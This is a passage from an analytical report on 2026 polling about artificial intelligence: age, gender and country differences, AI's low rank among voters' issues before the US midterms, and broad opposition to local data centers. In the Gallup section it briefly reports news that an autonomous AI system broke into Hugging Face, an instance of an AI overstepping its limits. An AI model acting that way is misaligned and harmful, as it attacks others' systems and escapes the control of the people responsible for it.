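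Differences between age groups are the clearest evidence that using AI does not necessarily lead to approving of it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group and are also the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Yet younger people worry less about how fast AI is moving. YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast.

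One possible explanation is worry about jobs. Seven in ten Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. A 22-year-old has a whole career at stake but has also grown up with apps that change every few months. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by asking the same people about both.

Chatbot use also probably doesn't explain the whole gap between men's and women's opinions of AI. Nearly the same share of men and women used chatbots in Pew's February survey, but Boudreau found that 58% of men under 55 had a favourable view of AI, compared with 36% of women under 55. Men use chatbots more often, which may account for some of the 22-point difference.

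People who knew more about AI tended to be more supportive of it in Horowitz and colleagues' American surveys. That could mean experience with AI makes people more supportive, or that people who already like AI are more eager to try it. Both explanations could be true while overall opinion gets worse, if non-users turn against AI faster than users warm to it.

### Countries where opinion is favourable

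An Ipsos survey of 32 countries in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The difference predates ChatGPT, since Indians were already far more hopeful about AI than Americans in the eight-country survey of 2019.

In the Ipsos survey of late 2021, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans and 31% of the French. In 2024 the figures were 83%, 39% and 41%. The American and Chinese increases could be due to chance, but the French one is too large for that. On this question, at least, opinion did not become more negative everywhere after ChatGPT's release.

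France's ten-point rise seems to conflict with the Swiss results, particularly as French-speaking Swiss became significantly less accepting of AI in medical decisions. Differences between the survey questions probably explain much of this. Ipsos asked about products and services in general, which could bring to mind a translation app, while the Swiss survey asked about decisions on loans and prisoners. People can like AI as a tool they choose to use and still object when somebody else uses it to make decisions about them.

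The same goes for the United States, where Ipsos and Pew seem to disagree about the direction of change. A person can agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and still be more concerned than excited about it. Ipsos also asks about nervousness and excitement separately, so people can say they feel both. In one Ipsos poll, 63% of Americans said AI products made them nervous, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*.

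The gap in opinion between rich and poor countries may be smaller than it looks, because the online samples in countries such as India and China lean towards educated city dwellers, who may have the most to gain from AI. But the gap is very large and has persisted for years. People in countries whose economies have grown quickly may also have better memories of what new technology brought them.

### Where AI stood before the 2026 midterms

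Gallup's open-ended question is the longest-running measure of how highly people rank AI among the country's problems. Every month Gallup telephones a random sample of American adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People may name more than one problem, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories.

The category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1% from January to September 2026. In July, about three of 1,200 people gave an answer in this category, judging by the detailed results from Gallup (2026). Most of that month's interviews, held from July 1 to 19, came before the news that an autonomous AI system had broken into Hugging Face. The category was at 1% in August and September, after that news, but with so few answers, the difference between 1% and almost nothing could be chance.

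Some people who worry about AI may give an answer that Gallup counts under another category. Someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot might just say "jobs". But Gallup recorded only 1% for unemployment and jobs in September, so the total would be tiny even if all of those people had AI in mind.

AI scored much higher in polls that gave respondents a list of issues. The table compares several of these polls from the months before the 3 November election. The last column shows AI's score divided by the leading issue's score.

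| Poll | How people answered | Leading issue | AI | AI relative to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Could call any number of issues among the most important to their vote | Economy, 85% | 35% | 41% |
| Navigator, September | Chose several priorities for the president and Congress | Inflation and cost of living, 60% | 16% | 27% |
| Puck, July | Chose two issues | Cost of living, 45% | 4% | 9% |
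| Puck, July | Chose one issue | Cost of living, 29% | 2% | 7% |
| Gallup, September | Named problems in their own words | Government and poor leadership, 30% | 1% (all technology) | 3% |

AI's score depends heavily on how many issues people can pick. Every issue scores lower when people can pick fewer, but AI falls much further than the leading issue. A voter who ranks AI fifth out of ten issues might well call it important if asked about each issue separately, but she would leave it out if she could choose only two. Many such voters would produce roughly the pattern in the table, in which about a third of people consider AI important and hardly anyone puts it first.

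The polls had different samples and dates, so the ratios are approximate. AP-NORC interviewed 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October, and its poll had a margin of error of 3.9 points, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In that poll AI trailed the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

Gallup also asked registered voters in October how important various issues were to their vote for Congress. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and Iran ranked highest. According to EconoTimes, 47% called the situation in Iran extremely important, and 30% said the same of data center construction. That 30% is high for such a local matter, and it suggests that voters were not indifferent to everything connected with AI.

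The economy led in almost every other poll too. In October, 84% of registered voters told Pew that it was very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters called it the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

The share of Americans who named AI as a priority for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026, according to Boudreau's figures. Congressional staff don't seem to have expected this. In an April survey of senior staff, only 6% thought AI or data centers would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% chose the cost of living (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). The staff were probably right about what would decide votes.

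### Opposition to data centers

Americans are far more united against data centers near their homes than against AI itself.

| Poll | Support one locally | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, December 2025 | not given | 32% | 17% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | not given | about 70% | 48% |
| Navigator, September 2026 | not given | 58% | 36% |
| UMass Amherst, September 2026 | 11% | 65% | nearly half |
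| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 21% | 72% | not given |

The table's figures come from Boudreau, Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) and EconoTimes. Only the two Navigator polls in the table can show a trend. In the nine months between them, opposition to data centers rose by 26 points and the share with an unfavourable view of AI rose by ten. The other differences partly reflect the answer choices. About one in four people in the UMass poll neither supported nor opposed a data center, which helps explain why it found only half as much support as Quinnipiac did.

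The share of people who thought data centers were bad for the whole country also rose, from 18% to 41%, so the opposition is more than a wish to have them built somewhere else. Local opposition alone wouldn't show this, because many people would also object to a motorway or a prison near their home.

The most common reason for opposing data centers was money. Boudreau found that 44% worried about data centers using too much energy and raising utility bills, and 38% about their use of scarce water. In an earlier Politico poll, 37% supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. The question was hypothetical, but a 14-point drop over $5 suggests that the initial support was shallow.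 Some people also told UMass that they distrusted AI and the industry in general, so some of the opposition is about AI itself.

Opposition to local data centers crosses party lines. Republicans in the UMass poll opposed one by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement were opposed by 42% to 25%.

### Why so few people vote on AI

About half of adults agreed with neither party on AI, so even voters who disliked where it was going often had no reason to choose a candidate based on the issue. Public agreement may give them even less reason, because a candidate gains little by promising what an opponent can promise just as easily. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of adults considered guardrails on AI important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

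Local ballot measures on data centers remove this difficulty, and the side opposing development won nearly all of them in November.

Timing also matters. Khatib (2026) notes in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* that gasoline prices jumped 9.1% in September 2026 and that energy as a whole cost 20.4% more than a year earlier. Voters had already paid those prices by the time they reached the polls, while much of what they feared from AI, such as widespread job losses, was still a prediction for most of them. Americans showed the same pattern in 2018, when many expected advanced AI to be bad for humanity but ranked it low among risks for the next ten years.

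AI can also influence votes that polls attribute to other issues. A woman whose electricity bill has gone up may blame the data center outside town, vote against the party in power, and tell a pollster that her main concern was the cost of living. Lange (2026), in *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*, reports that 48% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election named the cost of living as the top issue. Polls that ask for a single issue can't show how many of these voters had data centers in mind, but probably few did, because fuel, rent and groceries are larger expenses and rose for reasons that had little to do with AI.
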